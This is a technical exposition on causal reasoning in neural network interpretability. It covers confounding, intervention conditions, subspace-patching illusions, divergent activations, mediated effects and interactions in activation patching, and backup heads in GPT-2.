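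These results correctly predict the effect of replacing one natural activation with another. They would mislead a developer who planned to delete a or c and expected the output to change. Therefore, if the layer carries everything that affects the output, calling a feature unconfounded under natural interventions adds no information beyond its observed association with the output.

In a transformer, meeting that last condition requires patching the residual stream at every token position that can still affect the output. If the researcher patches only one token's vector, the other tokens' vectors still carry information about the original prompt. In ordinary runs, that information is correlated with that token's vector and also affects the output, so the detailed relation is confounded and the effect need not equal the association.

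### Letting the effects define the feature

A researcher could avoid the ambiguity by choosing features according to their effects. In *Multi-Level Cause-Effect Systems*, Chalupka, Perona and Eberhardt (2016) put two detailed states in the same class if setting the system to either one gives the same probability for every outcome. They call this division into classes the fundamental causal partition. A variable that records only the class satisfies the abstract invariance condition by construction, and it is the coarsest variable that keeps all the information about effects.

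For the output y in the invented network, the classes are the states with b = 1 and those with b = 0. The method would pick out b even if the researcher had started from u and v, because rewriting the states in new coordinates does not change their effects. This is an advantage over methods that take the features as given. The classes still depend on which outcome is chosen. If the network had a second output that depended on a, each of the four states would be in its own class.

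Chalupka and colleagues simulated 100 neurons and generated 10,000 images, each containing a horizontal bar, a vertical bar, both or neither. In half the neurons, a horizontal bar produced a joint pulse with probability 0.8, and a vertical bar produced a 30 Hz rhythm with the same probability. The other half did not respond to the images but fired rhythmically half the time. The learning algorithm recovered the four kinds of image and the four kinds of response. Clustering the neural recordings directly would have split each kind of response in two, according to whether the irrelevant rhythm was present.

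That simulation used experimental data. In purely observational data, a hidden common cause may affect both the detailed state and the outcome. The analyst can still group states into observational classes by the outcomes that usually accompany them. By the causal coarsening theorem, each causal class generally consists of one or more complete observational classes. States in the same observational class therefore normally have the same effect, though confounding may put states with the same effect into different observational classes.

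In the hypothetical hospital, for example, treated and untreated patients recover at different rates, so they form two observational classes, but the treatment has no effect, so there is only one causal class. An exception to the theorem would need a coincidence, such as a helpful treatment whose benefit exactly offset the more severe illness of the patients who received it.

The theorem lets a researcher sort the detailed states into observational classes, test one state from each class instead of every state, and merge the classes that turn out to have the same effect.

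The exact version seems harder to apply to a language model, whose output is a list of probabilities for tens of thousands of tokens. Two different activations will seldom produce identical lists, so most causal classes would probably contain a single activation. A researcher would have to choose a coarser outcome, such as whether a reply is toxic, and treat nearly equal probabilities of that outcome as equal. The learning algorithm already merges clusters with similar effects, so some judgement about what counts as similar is unavoidable. The resulting feature also may not lie along a direction.

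### Testing for causes that the simpler model ignores

A simpler model may also fail because it omits something that matters. Méloux and colleagues compared more than 30 ways of scoring a proposed explanation, using ten simulated systems that each had a known valid explanation. The systems included a gas, a population of predators and prey, a microprocessor, and a small transformer compiled from a known program. For each system, they also constructed explanations that were wrong in specific ways.

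The best measure was their own, the causal abstraction error. To compute it, they intervene at random on the simpler model and on the detailed system, then average the mismatch between the two. In one version, whenever they set a variable in the simpler model, they draw a compatible detailed state at random. This should expose an ambiguous feature such as u, since different draws with u = 0.5 give different outputs. They also randomly change the detailed variables that the simpler model ignores, which should make no difference if those variables are irrelevant.

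Méloux and colleagues call one of their controlled tests "hidden confounder". The simpler model predicts the final numbers of predators and prey from the initial numbers. The detailed system contains an additional resource, r, and multiplies the final number of prey by 1 + γr. The simpler model is valid only when γ is zero, which makes the resource irrelevant.

The causal abstraction error for the invalid model was close to one when the test changed the resource and close to zero when it did not. Interchange intervention accuracy, the usual score for neural networks, also missed the problem. In the controlled tests, it detected only two of the six kinds of error, while the causal abstraction error detected all six. The variants that did not change ignored variables missed both the hidden resource and a concealed backup route to the output.

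This is good evidence for changing the variables that an explanation leaves out, but it comes mainly from small examples built for the purpose. Only two of the benchmark's main systems, a logic circuit and a gene network, have ignored variables to change. The measure also takes the alignment map as given. Méloux and colleagues acknowledge that it therefore does not rule out maps made complicated enough to pass.

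The resource affects the final number of prey but not the initial populations, so it is not a confounder in the usual sense. If it varied independently of the initial populations, the association between initial and final numbers would still equal the effect. The test detects an omitted cause, which may or may not be a confounder. Suppose a simpler model of the invented network includes a and y but ignores b. Changing b changes y, so the model fails the test whether or not topic and rudeness are correlated across prompts, but a is confounded only if they are. To tell these cases apart, the researcher must also compare a's association with y to the effect of setting a.

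## Interventions that change more than their target

Setting a unit's value reveals the unit's effect only if the manipulation affects the output through that unit alone. A placebo effect can violate this condition. Suppose a drug does nothing, but patients recover more often when they are given a pill. An experimenter tosses a coin to decide who gets the drug, gives the others nothing, and finds that the people who took it recover more often. The coin toss rules out confounding by severity, age or anything else about the patients. But giving someone the pill causes them both to take the drug and to be more likely to recover, so the manipulation itself is a common cause.

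### Conditions for an intervention

In 2003, the philosophers James Woodward and Christopher Hitchcock set out conditions that exclude such cases. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability* lists four requirements for a manipulation I to count as an intervention on X with respect to Y:

- I alone determines X, which no longer depends on its earlier causes.
- I does not affect Y by a route that avoids X. The placebo breaks this rule.
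- Nothing that causes I affects Y by a route that avoids X. An experimenter who looks at the air pressure before setting a barometer's needle breaks this rule. The needle will then predict storms, although moving it does not cause them.
- I leaves the other causes of Y as they were, apart from those through which X acts.

Pearl's do(X = x) meets these conditions by definition, but a real manipulation may not. A researcher can check the conditions without already knowing whether X affects Y, because they do not refer to that effect.

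Eberhardt and Scheines (2006), in *Interventions and Causal Inference*, call an intervention on a variable X structural if it cuts X off from its causes, as random assignment does, and parametric if it changes X but leaves those causes with some influence. Giving everyone in a study an extra $10,000 a year is parametric, because income still depends on education and family background. In a footnote, they mention "fat-hand" interventions, which make correlated changes to two variables, and exclude them from their theorems. Adding a "topic" steering vector is a fat-hand intervention in this sense if the vector also contains rudeness because of the data used to fit it.

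Some interventions are unavoidably fat-handed. *Why there isn't inter-level causation in mechanisms* (2015) uses this idea to explain how a mechanism relates to its parts without treating the relation as causal. Similarly, in the invented network, u is half the sum of a and b, so nobody can change u without changing a or b, however well the experiment is designed.

### Zeroing, averaging, resampling and steering

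To find out what a unit does, researchers often replace its value with zero, its average, or its value on another randomly chosen prompt (resampling). All three methods make the unit's value independent of the current prompt and change nothing else directly, so they satisfy Woodward's conditions when X is the unit itself.

Steering is a parametric intervention, which means the steered unit still depends on its usual causes. If a researcher adds 1 to unit a on every prompt, a still varies with the topic, so its association with y across the steered runs is as confounded as before. Comparing each prompt with and without steering avoids this problem. If the researcher instead steered more strongly on rude prompts and then compared strong with weak steering across prompts, rudeness would confound the comparison.

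Subspace patching overwrites an activation's component along a chosen direction and leaves everything orthogonal to that direction unchanged. The component then no longer depends on the prompt, but the patch may also change other features if their directions are not orthogonal to the chosen one.

Woodward's conditions leave open which value to use, and the choice can matter a great deal. Suppose units b and c both equal R, so on half the prompts both are 1 and on the other half both are 0. On ordinary prompts, the output is always 1 if it is computed as |2b − 1| and always 0 if it is computed as |b − c|.

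| Manipulation | Mean of \|2b − 1\| | Mean of \|b − c\| |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 0 |
| Set b to zero | 1 | 0.5 |
| Set b to its average, 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Resample b | 1 | 0.5 |
| Add 1 to b | 2 | 1 |
| Resample b and c together | 1 | 0 |

Averaging gives b a value it never has on a real prompt, so |2b − 1| falls to 0. Zeroing and resampling give b an ordinary value but set it independently of c, so |b − c| changes. Zero is an ordinary value for b, but it would be extreme for a unit that normally stays between 4 and 6. Copying both units from one prompt leaves both outputs unchanged, but it cannot isolate what b does by itself.

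*Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (Liu and Chen, 2026) mentions two methods meant to limit such side effects. Causal scrubbing resamples activations to keep them close to the natural distribution, and optimal ablation chooses the replacement value that causes the least distortion.

### A patch that works through an idle direction

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, show how a subspace patch can produce the expected output without changing the variable that the network normally uses. Patching from prompt A into prompt B along a unit vector v gives

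h_new = h_B + (v·h_A − v·h_B) v

The size of the change depends on how the two prompts differ along v. But one part of v may account for that difference while another part affects the output.

The smallest example from Makelov and colleagues is a network that copies its input x. It has hidden units h₁ = x, h₂ = 0 and h₃ = x, and its output is 2h₂ + h₃. Unit h₁ varies with the input but has no effect on the output. Unit h₂ would affect the output but is always zero, so they call it dormant. Unit h₃ carries the input to the output. If the base input is −1 and the source input is 1, patching only in the plane of h₁ and h₂ leaves h₃ at −1.

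| Patched | New (h₁, h₂) | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | (−1, 0) | −1 |
| h₁ | (1, 0) | −1 |
| h₂ | (−1, 0) | −1 |
| Both units | (1, 0) | −1 |
| The diagonal direction (1, 1) | (0, 1) | 1 |

With h₁ on the horizontal axis and h₂ on the vertical axis, the natural activations lie at (−1, 0) and (1, 0), and only vertical movement affects the output. The patch takes the source's position along v, the rising diagonal, and keeps the base's position along the falling diagonal. The result is (0, 1), so the patch has turned a horizontal difference between the prompts into vertical movement. If v makes an angle θ with the horizontal axis, the vertical movement equals the horizontal difference times cos θ sin θ, which is largest at 45 degrees. That is the angle here, so the vertical movement is 2 × 0.5 = 1, and the weight of 2 on h₂ raises the output from −1 to 1.

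Whether the patch meets Woodward's conditions depends on which variable the researcher claims to have set. If it is h₃, the patch resembles the placebo, because h₃ stays at −1 and the output changes by another route. If it is h₁, the patch is fat-handed, because it also changes h₂.

But suppose the claim is about p = h₁ + h₂, with q = h₁ − h₂ and h₃ held fixed. The patch is then a proper intervention. The output equals p − q + h₃, and p, q and h₃ all equal x on natural inputs. Forcing p to 1 gives an output of 1 on every input. The output is also 1 when p is naturally 1, so p is not confounded. Unit h₁ has the same association with the output but no effect on it, so it is confounded.

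### The same test in GPT-2

Makelov and colleagues looked for this pattern in GPT-2 Small, using a name task like the one Sutter and colleagues later gave to Pythia models. The right answer is the name the sentence has not repeated. Earlier work had found that attention heads signal whether the repeated name came first or second, and that the MLP in layer 8 contributes little.

They used distributed alignment search to find one direction for this signal in the MLP's hidden units and another in the residual stream after that layer. They then removed the part of each direction that has no effect on later computation. In the MLP, they could identify this part exactly, because a matrix maps the 3,072 hidden units to 768 output coordinates, so at least 2,304 dimensions have no effect. In the residual stream, they approximated it by the part that has no effect on three important attention heads.

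| Patched | Reduction in score gap | Answers changed |
|---|---|---|
| MLP direction | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| MLP direction, ignored part removed | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Whole MLP | −8% | 0.0% |
| Residual stream direction | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| Residual stream direction, ignored part removed | 127.5% | 63.1% |
| Whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |

The score gap is how much higher the model scores the right name than the wrong one. A reduction above 100% means the wrong name scores higher on average.

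The MLP direction loses most of its effect without the ignored part, as the diagonal would, but the residual stream direction loses little. Makelov and colleagues also searched for a direction in an MLP with random weights and added the resulting change to the trained MLP's output. This reduced the score gap more than the direction in the trained MLP did, so a direction of this kind can exist regardless of what the MLP has learned.

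"Is This the Subspace You Are Looking For?" shows that patching a subspace can change a model's output by activating a pathway that is normally dormant. It found such patches for facts, which could make a model place the Eiffel Tower in Rome. This may explain why editing a fact can succeed in layers that do not seem to store it. The paper recommends searching for subspaces in the residual stream, since all updates at a token pass through it, and confirming the result with other tests.

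### The reply

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), who developed distributed alignment search, rejected the word "illusion" in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*. They regard these directions as discoveries about the geometry of representations. Natural activations often vary along directions that later computation ignores, so a good direction may include some of that variation.

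Their main technical objection is that a good direction can fail the test of removing its ignored part. In the copying network, the direction of h₃ is (0, 0, 1), and removing the ignored part leaves (0, 0.4, 0.2). They calculate that patching along this remainder, with a base input of 1 and a source input of 5, gives 1.8 instead of 5. The unit that carries the signal would therefore count as illusory.

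That result depends on the length of the vector. The patching formula requires a unit vector, and (0, 0.4, 0.2) is shorter. After rescaling, the patch gives 5, which is the full effect. Wu and colleagues note that Makelov and colleagues' code does rescale the vector, and expect this to increase the lost effect, but in this example it removes the loss.

The example still shows a weakness in the test, because the diagonal direction also passes it after rescaling. Both directions leave a multiple of (0, 2, 1), which includes h₃. The test is more informative for GPT-2's MLP. The signal that the model normally uses bypasses the MLP through the residual stream, so the remainder cannot include it.

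Wu and colleagues also consider the MLP result too weak to matter. The intervention changed 4% of answers, which they treat as a failure to find anything, compared with about 85% in their own study of another model. They note that the score gap can halve without changing behaviour, for example if the right name's probability falls from 0.505 to 0.5025. Makelov and colleagues had already argued that several components usually share a task, so one that closes half the gap is significant. This is reasonable, but even a larger effect would not show that the model normally uses the direction.

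The objection to the fact experiments is stronger. Makelov and colleagues fitted each direction to a single pair of facts, so the direction may only return the source's answer. The name experiment avoids this problem because they tested its direction on new names and sentence templates.

The two groups agree about most of the evidence. Wu and colleagues repeated the name experiment and found accuracies of 70% in the residual stream and 4% in the MLP. Makelov and colleagues acknowledge that rotating the copying network's coordinates gives the diagonal the role of h₃. They also accept that an MLP could contain two real signals that cancel, like p and −q, but think this is unlikely to be common.

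The results with random weights support Makelov and colleagues' most important point for interpretability, that a successful patch inside an MLP is poor evidence that training put the variable there. The results do not show that the measured effect is wrong. Researchers still disagree about whether to call it an "illusion" and how often such patches mislead researchers in practice.

### Activations that no prompt produces

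The diagonal patch creates an activation that no input produces. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks*, prove that patching coordinates stays within the region of natural activations for every pair of activations only if that region is a box with sides parallel to the axes. If the region is a disc of radius 1, for example, combining the first coordinate of (1, 0) with the second coordinate of (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which is about 1.41 from the centre and so outside the disc. Grant and colleagues also measured divergence from natural activations in three common methods: adding a difference of means, reconstructing activations with a sparse autoencoder, and a version of distributed alignment search.

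They call divergence harmless to a claim about a computation if the divergence doesn't affect that computation. For instance, if a network uses only the sign of a feature, a patch can give the feature an unusual size without changing the output. They call divergence "pernicious" if it activates a pathway that is inactive on natural inputs, or if it creates a change that appears only in other contexts. Whether a particular divergence is harmless can therefore depend on the claim being tested.

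Their worked example has three units with a ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. The network answers A if any unit is active and B otherwise. The natural activations are (1, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 1, 0) for class A, and (0, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1, 1) for class B. The difference of the class means is (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5), and adding it to either class B activation changes the answer to A. After the addition, the only active unit for (0, 0, 1, 0) computes h₁ + h₂ − h₃ − h₄, which is never positive on natural activations. For (0, 0, 1, 1), the active unit is one that class A also uses.

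Grant and colleagues attribute the change of answer to divergence because the answer stops changing when they move the activation to the nearest mixture of class A activations. But that mixture is (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0), the mean of class A, and the network answers B there too. This correction also cancels the change for (0, 0, 1, 1), which never activated the silent unit. So it does not isolate the silent unit's contribution.

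As a remedy, they add a term to the training of the alignment map:

½‖ĥ − h_CL‖² − ½ cos(ĥ, h_CL)

Here ĥ is the patched activation and h_CL is the average of natural activations that have the values the patch should produce. In a language model with 7 billion parameters, giving this term a small weight reduced divergence without lowering interchange intervention accuracy. In a synthetic task, training on a version of this term alone reduced a measure of the distance between natural and patched activations from 0.032 to 0.007, and the map worked better on new classes. The term discourages harmless divergence as well as harmful divergence. An average of natural activations can also behave unnaturally, as the mean of class A does.

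### Planting hidden pathways

In an ordinary model, nobody knows which successful patches depended on a hidden pathway. Liu and Chen created cases where they did know, by adding pathways to four language models. Each added unit computes

a = ReLU(u·x − t)

where x is the input to a later MLP, u is a direction, and t is slightly above the largest value of u·x on any benchmark prompt. The unit is therefore silent on all those prompts, but an intervention can push u·x past t and affect the answer. Each configuration has 24 such units. Running an intervention with the pathways on and then off shows exactly how much they contributed.

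In three designs, the pathway produces activity outside a unit's normal range. One design uses new units, another uses one existing neuron, and the third uses 64 existing neurons. A fourth design spreads the signal over 128 neurons and keeps each within its normal range, so only the combination of activity is unusual.

Liu and Chen ran 1,405,500 interventions in 928 configurations. The main tasks were choosing between "he" and "she" and between "is" and "are". They trained distributed alignment search with the planted pathways present. The table shows how often, when the search succeeded, those pathways supplied more than half the decision margin.

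| Model | Pronouns, out-of-range designs | Pronouns, in-range design | Verbs, out-of-range designs | Verbs, in-range design |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 90–95% | 17% | 0–7% | 7% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 81–91% | 16% | 17–26% | 18% |
| Pythia-6.9B | 86–97% | 6% | 46–47% | 14% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 95–100% | 25% | 47–76% | 38% |

The search optimises only the output, so it can use any pathway that easily changes the answer. When Liu and Chen excluded the main directions of natural variation and the direction found in the unmodified model, the search still succeeded on 8–26% of pronoun examples with the out-of-range designs. In 76–100% of those successes, the effect came mainly from planted pathways.

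These percentages do not estimate how common hidden pathways are in ordinary models. Liu and Chen made the planted ones strong, so that exceeding the natural range by one standard deviation shifts the difference between the two answers' scores by about 3.

Distance from natural activations at the patched site did not identify the misleading successes. On pronouns, two common distance measures had AUROCs between 0.21 and 0.46, so the misleading patches tended to be closer to natural activations than the genuine ones. One possible reason is that a small change is enough to trigger a planted pathway, while the model's own mechanism often requires a larger one.

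Liu and Chen's own test measures effects further downstream. They rerun the intervention with every later MLP neuron restricted to the range it has on natural prompts with the same answer, and measure how much of the decision margin disappears. The AUROC was 0.82–1.00 for the out-of-range designs, but only 0.39–0.70 for the in-range design in the three larger models. Projecting later activations onto nearby natural ones raised the in-range scores to 0.73–0.85 in most cases, but not for pronouns in Qwen (0.48).

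They also tried penalising unnatural downstream activity during the search in GPT-2. On pronouns with the out-of-range designs, the penalty reduced the share of successes that relied mainly on planted pathways from at least 98.5% to under 5%, but it also lowered the success rate from 94–98% to 87–89%. It did not fix the restricted search, where at least 92% of the remaining successes still came from planted pathways.

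In unmodified models, the downstream test flagged at most 0.8% of successes from standard interventions. The main exception was the restricted search on verbs in Qwen, where it flagged 49 of 154 successes in one setting. With planted pathways, the same threshold flagged 80–94% of misleading successes for the out-of-range designs but at most 2.6% for the in-range design, so the low rates in unmodified models are weak evidence about unusual combinations. Liu and Chen also patched only the residual stream, where Makelov and colleagues expected fewer problems, so the results do not show how often patches inside an MLP mislead.

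### Whether natural states are the right standard

Requiring every patched state to be natural would rule out some of the most useful experiments. Random assignment is informative because it produces combinations that would otherwise be rare or absent, such as a severely ill patient who receives no treatment. Similarly, a researcher can learn that unit c, the unused copy of b, has no effect only by creating a state with c = 0 and b = 1, which no prompt produces.

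Woodward's conditions do not require natural states, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy relates effects to background circumstances, because in a nonlinear system the effect of X can depend on the values of other causes. An effect measured in an unnatural state is real in that state but may not hold on ordinary prompts.

A developer who plans to delete a unit needs to know how the network behaves after the deletion, even if that puts it in an unusual state. But a researcher who wants to explain ordinary behaviour needs evidence that the later components still worked as they do on ordinary prompts. Getting the expected answer is not enough evidence of this, because of the circularity Jørgensen and colleagues identified.

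Liu and Chen's downstream test suits the second purpose, since it allows new combinations at the patched site and checks the effects downstream. But it could mislead the developer. If a later unit computed |b − c|, it would be inactive on every prompt, so any activity in it would count as an artefact under the test, yet deleting c would activate that unit on every rude prompt.

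## Bypass paths and interactions between components

An intervention that changes only its target can still give a result that depends on the rest of the network. Suppose a later unit becomes active only when two attention heads are both active. Disabling one head then changes the output only if the other is active. Statisticians call this an interaction, meaning that the effect of one head depends on the state of the other. It is easily mistaken for confounding because the effects of the two heads seem mixed together, but no common cause is distorting the comparison.

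### Total, direct and indirect effects

Epidemiologists encounter interactions when they ask how much of a treatment's effect passes through a mediator. In *Direct and Indirect Effects*, Pearl (2001) imagines a drug that causes headaches. Patients take aspirin for the headaches, and the aspirin may also affect the disease. The drug's total effect is the change in recovery when patients take it and whatever aspirin they then choose. Its direct effect excludes any effect through aspirin. The controlled direct effect is measured with aspirin fixed at a chosen dose, while the natural direct effect is measured with aspirin fixed at the dose each patient would take without the drug. The natural indirect effect is the change in recovery when patients don't get the drug but do get the aspirin they would have taken with it.

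In a linear model, the natural direct and indirect effects add up to the total effect, but in other models they may not. Pearl describes a patient who takes aspirin only when taking a drug, and for whom the drug works only with aspirin. The natural direct effect is zero because the patient takes no aspirin without the drug. If aspirin does nothing by itself, the natural indirect effect is also zero, even though the patient recovers after taking the drug.

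Measuring natural effects requires observing the same patient both with and without the drug, which is rarely possible. A researcher can easily make the equivalent measurement in a network by running it on two prompts, saving the activations and combining them in a third run.

### Four runs of the network

A transformer's residual stream carries its existing contents past each component to later layers, and an attention head also runs in parallel with the other heads in its layer. In *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026) call these routes around a component its bypass and work out what they imply for activation patching.

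The researcher needs a clean prompt and a corrupted one, which differs from it in a way that changes the answer. Write y(1, 1) for the output of the clean run and y(0, 0) for that of the corrupted run, where the first number refers to the component and the second to its bypass. Then y(0, 1) is the output when the researcher patches the component's corrupted value into the clean run, and y(1, 0) is the output of the reverse patch. Later layers recompute their activations in every case. The definitions are:

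pure indirect effect = y(1, 0) − y(0, 0)

pure direct effect = y(0, 1) − y(0, 0)

interaction = y(1, 1) − y(1, 0) − y(0, 1) + y(0, 0)

The reverse patch measures the pure indirect effect, which is the component's effect in the corrupted run. The more common patch, from corrupted into clean, measures the component's effect in the clean run, y(1, 1) − y(0, 1). This equals the pure indirect effect plus the interaction, because y(1, 0) and y(0, 0) cancel in the sum. Adding all three quantities gives the total effect, y(1, 1) − y(0, 0).

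Vaidyanathan and colleagues call the result of the common patch the "natural indirect effect", a term Pearl used for what they call the "pure indirect effect".

In the next table, a is the component and b is its bypass. Both are 1 on the clean prompt and 0 on the corrupted one.

| Output | Pure indirect | Pure direct | Interaction | Total | Effect of a in the clean run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
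| a AND b | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| a OR b | 1 | 1 | −1 | 1 | 0 |
| a + b | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 1 |

With AND, restoring a in the corrupted run has no effect because b is still missing, but removing a from the clean run destroys the output. With OR, restoring a is enough to recover the output, but removing it makes no difference because b is still there. A researcher who used only the common patch, removing components from the clean run, would conclude that a redundant component does nothing. In 2024, Stefan Heimersheim and Neel Nanda had already explained differences between the two patches in terms of AND and OR.

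Ikram and VanderWeele (2015), in *A proposed clinical and biological interpretation of mediated interaction*, give a medical example of the AND pattern. Acid reflux inflames the oesophagus, and the inflammation can lead to cancer only if the reflux continues, because otherwise the damage heals. They contrast this with radiation damage to the gonads, which is permanent and causes infertility even after the exposure ends. They argue that an interaction is useful information about a disease, although statisticians often treat it as a nuisance.

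Both patches measure a real effect of the component, one with the bypass in its clean state and the other with the bypass in its corrupted state. Which one is called the pure indirect effect depends on which prompt the researcher calls clean. If we swap the clean and corrupted labels, each patch measures what the other did before, with the sign reversed, and the AND row turns into the OR row with every sign reversed. The word "pure" is therefore misleading, because it suggests that this effect is the component's own contribution and that the interaction contaminates the other measurement.

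### The recanting witness

Vaidyanathan and colleagues connect the bypass to an older problem. Avin, Shpitser and Pearl (2005), in *Identifiability of Path-Specific Effects*, consider AZT, an AIDS drug that can cause pneumonia. Pneumonia affects survival directly and also leads doctors to prescribe antibiotics, which affect survival. To work out how AZT would affect survival if doctors prescribed antibiotics as though the patient had not taken AZT, we have to give pneumonia two values at once. Its direct effect on survival uses the value it has with AZT, and its effect on the prescription uses the value it has without AZT. Avin and colleagues call such a variable a recanting witness.

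Even a complete set of experiments provably cannot determine the effect along chosen paths in general. Suppose a third of patients get pneumonia without AZT and two-thirds get it with AZT. AZT might cause pneumonia in a third of patients and make no difference to the rest. Or it might protect the third who would otherwise have fallen ill and cause pneumonia in everyone else. Every trial would give the same results in both cases, because no patient can both take AZT and not take it, but the effect along the chosen paths can differ.

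The residual stream just before a component is a recanting witness in this sense. The pure indirect effect requires it to have its clean value as input to the component and its corrupted value along the path that bypasses the component. In a network, however, the researcher can save the results computed from each value and use them in a single run, which removes the obstacle that Avin and colleagues identified.

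A recanting witness does not cause the interaction. Pearl's aspirin example has an interaction but no recanting witness. A recanting witness can also occur in a linear model with no interaction, and Avin and colleagues note that experiments can determine path-specific effects in linear models.

### When the interaction is large

Later layers receive the component's output and its bypass added together. Suppose the final output is a function Ψ of this sum, and that switching from the corrupted to the clean prompt changes the component by δ_M and the bypass by δ_B. Vaidyanathan and colleagues prove that

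interaction = δ_Mᵀ H̄ δ_B

where H̄ is the matrix of second derivatives of Ψ, averaged over the states between the four runs. For example, if Ψ(z) = z² and the component and bypass each go from 0 to 1, the interaction is 4 − 1 − 1 + 0 = 2, which is the second derivative of z². The interaction is zero if Ψ is linear over these states. It is usually small if the two prompts produce similar activations.

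Some of the curvature can come from how the researcher scores the output. Suppose the component and the bypass each add 2 to the log-odds of the right answer, starting from 0. There is no interaction in log-odds. But the probabilities are 0.50 with neither, 0.88 with either one and 0.98 with both, which gives an interaction of −0.28, as if the two were partly redundant.

Vaidyanathan and colleagues ranked attention heads using each of the two patches and compared the rankings to see how much the interaction matters in practice. A rank correlation of 1 means the rankings are the same.

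| Task | Change in the corrupted prompt | Model | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject-verb agreement | One word switches between singular and plural | GPT-2 small | 0.996 |
| Name task | The two names swap places | GPT-2 small | 0.919 |
| Gender bias | One gendered word changes | GPT-2 small | 0.603 |
| Finding a later year | The first year now ends in 01 | GPT-2 small | 0.513 |
| Name task | New names, with none repeated | GPT-2 small | 0.509 |
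| Name task | New names, with none repeated | GPT-2 medium | 0.15 |
| Finding a later year | The first year now ends in 01 | GPT-2 XL | 0.10 |

The two GPT-2 small rows for the name task use the same model and the same clean prompts, so the difference between 0.919 and 0.509 comes entirely from the corrupted prompts. A claim that one head matters more than another is therefore incomplete unless it specifies the corrupted prompt and the direction of the patch.

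The interaction is much rarer in transformers that the compiler Tracr builds from known programs. Researchers use these transformers to test methods for finding circuits. In 99 of 129 of them, the interaction was below 0.00001 for every component and pair of inputs. Tracr stores each program variable in its own directions in the residual stream, and each operation reads only the variables it needs, so the effects of a component and its bypass usually just add up. A method that ranks components correctly in these models may not do so in a trained one.

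### Backup heads

In 2023, Kevin Wang and others identified 26 of GPT-2 small's 144 attention heads as the circuit for the name task, where the right answer is the name that is not repeated. Some of these heads detect the repeated name, others pass on which name to avoid, and three "name movers" copy the remaining name to the output. When the researchers disabled the name movers, they found that eight other heads, which they called backups, still had a noticeable effect on the answer.

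Vaidyanathan and colleagues measured both effects for every head over 1,000 pairs of prompts, using corrupted prompts with no repeated name. The numbers are changes in the score gap between the right and wrong names, and "9.6" means head 6 in layer 9.

| Head | Role | Pure indirect effect | Interaction | Effect in the clean run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9 | Name mover | 2.575 | −2.281 | 0.294 |
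| 9.6 | Name mover | 1.085 | −1.558 | −0.473 |
| 10.10 | Backup | 0.481 | −0.368 | 0.113 |
| 5.5 | Helps detect the repeated name | 0.020 | 1.062 | 1.082 |
| 8.6 | Passes on which name to avoid | −0.021 | 1.236 | 1.214 |
| 10.7 | Raises the wrong name's score | −1.614 | 0.365 | −1.249 |

Each ranking misses some heads that matter. Head 9.6 has the second-largest pure effect of all 144 heads, but it ranks 142nd by its effect in the clean run, where it appears to be harmful. The heads that detect the repeated name have almost no pure effect. The corrupted prompt contains no repeated name, so restoring one of these heads gives the later heads little they can use.

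Four of the eight backups behave much like name movers. They rank between 4th and 12th by pure effect, but between 15th and 128th by effect in the clean run. Vaidyanathan and colleagues conclude that the common patch undervalues backups, which is true of these four. Even so, a researcher who kept the top 26 heads by effect in the clean run would miss only one of them.

Negative interactions did not reliably identify backups, although they look like the OR pattern. Vaidyanathan and colleagues tested this by disabling all three name movers and measuring the other heads' effects again. The effects of three of the four backups that resemble name movers changed by no more than 0.02, so these heads were not making up for the missing ones. The effect of head 10.2, whose interaction is only −0.074, rose from 0.05 to 0.31. Head 11.2, whose interaction is close to zero, went from lowering the score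 gap by 0.36 to raising it by 0.24.

The interaction in the table is with the rest of the network as a whole, so researchers cannot use it to identify which other heads are responsible, and opposite interactions with different heads may cancel out. To find a backup, researchers have to disable the heads it might replace.

Disabling more heads can also have a smaller effect. When Vaidyanathan and colleagues replaced the outputs of the 26 circuit heads with their values on the corrupted prompt, the score gap fell by 4.75. Replacing all 144 heads lowered it by only 3.68. The 118 heads outside the circuit help the model when the circuit is intact, since replacing them alone lowers the gap by 1.44. But once the circuit's outputs have been replaced, they shift the scores toward the wrong name, and replacing them too raises the gap by 1.08.

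MLPs can overlap in the same way. On the task of finding a later year, removing the prompt-specific output of one early MLP lowered the score by 0.374, and removing the next one's lowered it by 0.517. Removing both lowered it by 1.107, which is 0.216 more than the sum of the separate drops, so measuring the two MLPs separately understates their combined effect.

### What patching one site at a time cannot detect

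Circuit explanations often assume that a head's effect stays the same when another part of the network changes. In *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?*, Kadu, Kalyanasundaram and Krishnan (2026) work out when patching one site at a time could reveal that this assumption is wrong.

Let p be the output of one head and q the output of a later head that reads p. Suppose both are 0 on the clean prompt and the later head copies p, so q = p unless the researcher sets q directly. The table compares two hypotheses about how the final output depends on p and q.

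| Manipulation | p | q | First hypothesis: p + q | Second hypothesis: p + q + p(q − p) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Set p to 2 and let q follow | 2 | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| Set q to 3 | 0 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Set p to 2 and hold q at 0 | 2 | 0 | 2 | −2 |
| Set p to 2 and q to 3 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 7 |

The extra term p(q − p) is zero whenever the researcher patches only one head and lets the rest of the network respond, because setting p makes q equal to p, and setting q leaves p at 0. No amount of data from these single-head patches can separate the hypotheses, but either of the last two manipulations can.

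More generally, if q = mp + c and the clean value of p is p₀, any multiple of (p − p₀)(q − mp − c) is zero on both lines. Kadu and colleagues calculate how much this leaves undetermined if the output is a polynomial of degree three or less, which has 10 coefficients in two variables. Along each line, the polynomial becomes a cubic in one variable, with 4 coefficients. Because the lines share a point, together they fix 7 dimensions and leave 3, or 30.0%, undetermined. With five sites, the polynomial has 56 coefficients, and patching one site at a time fixes 16 dimensions, leaving 71.4% undetermined.

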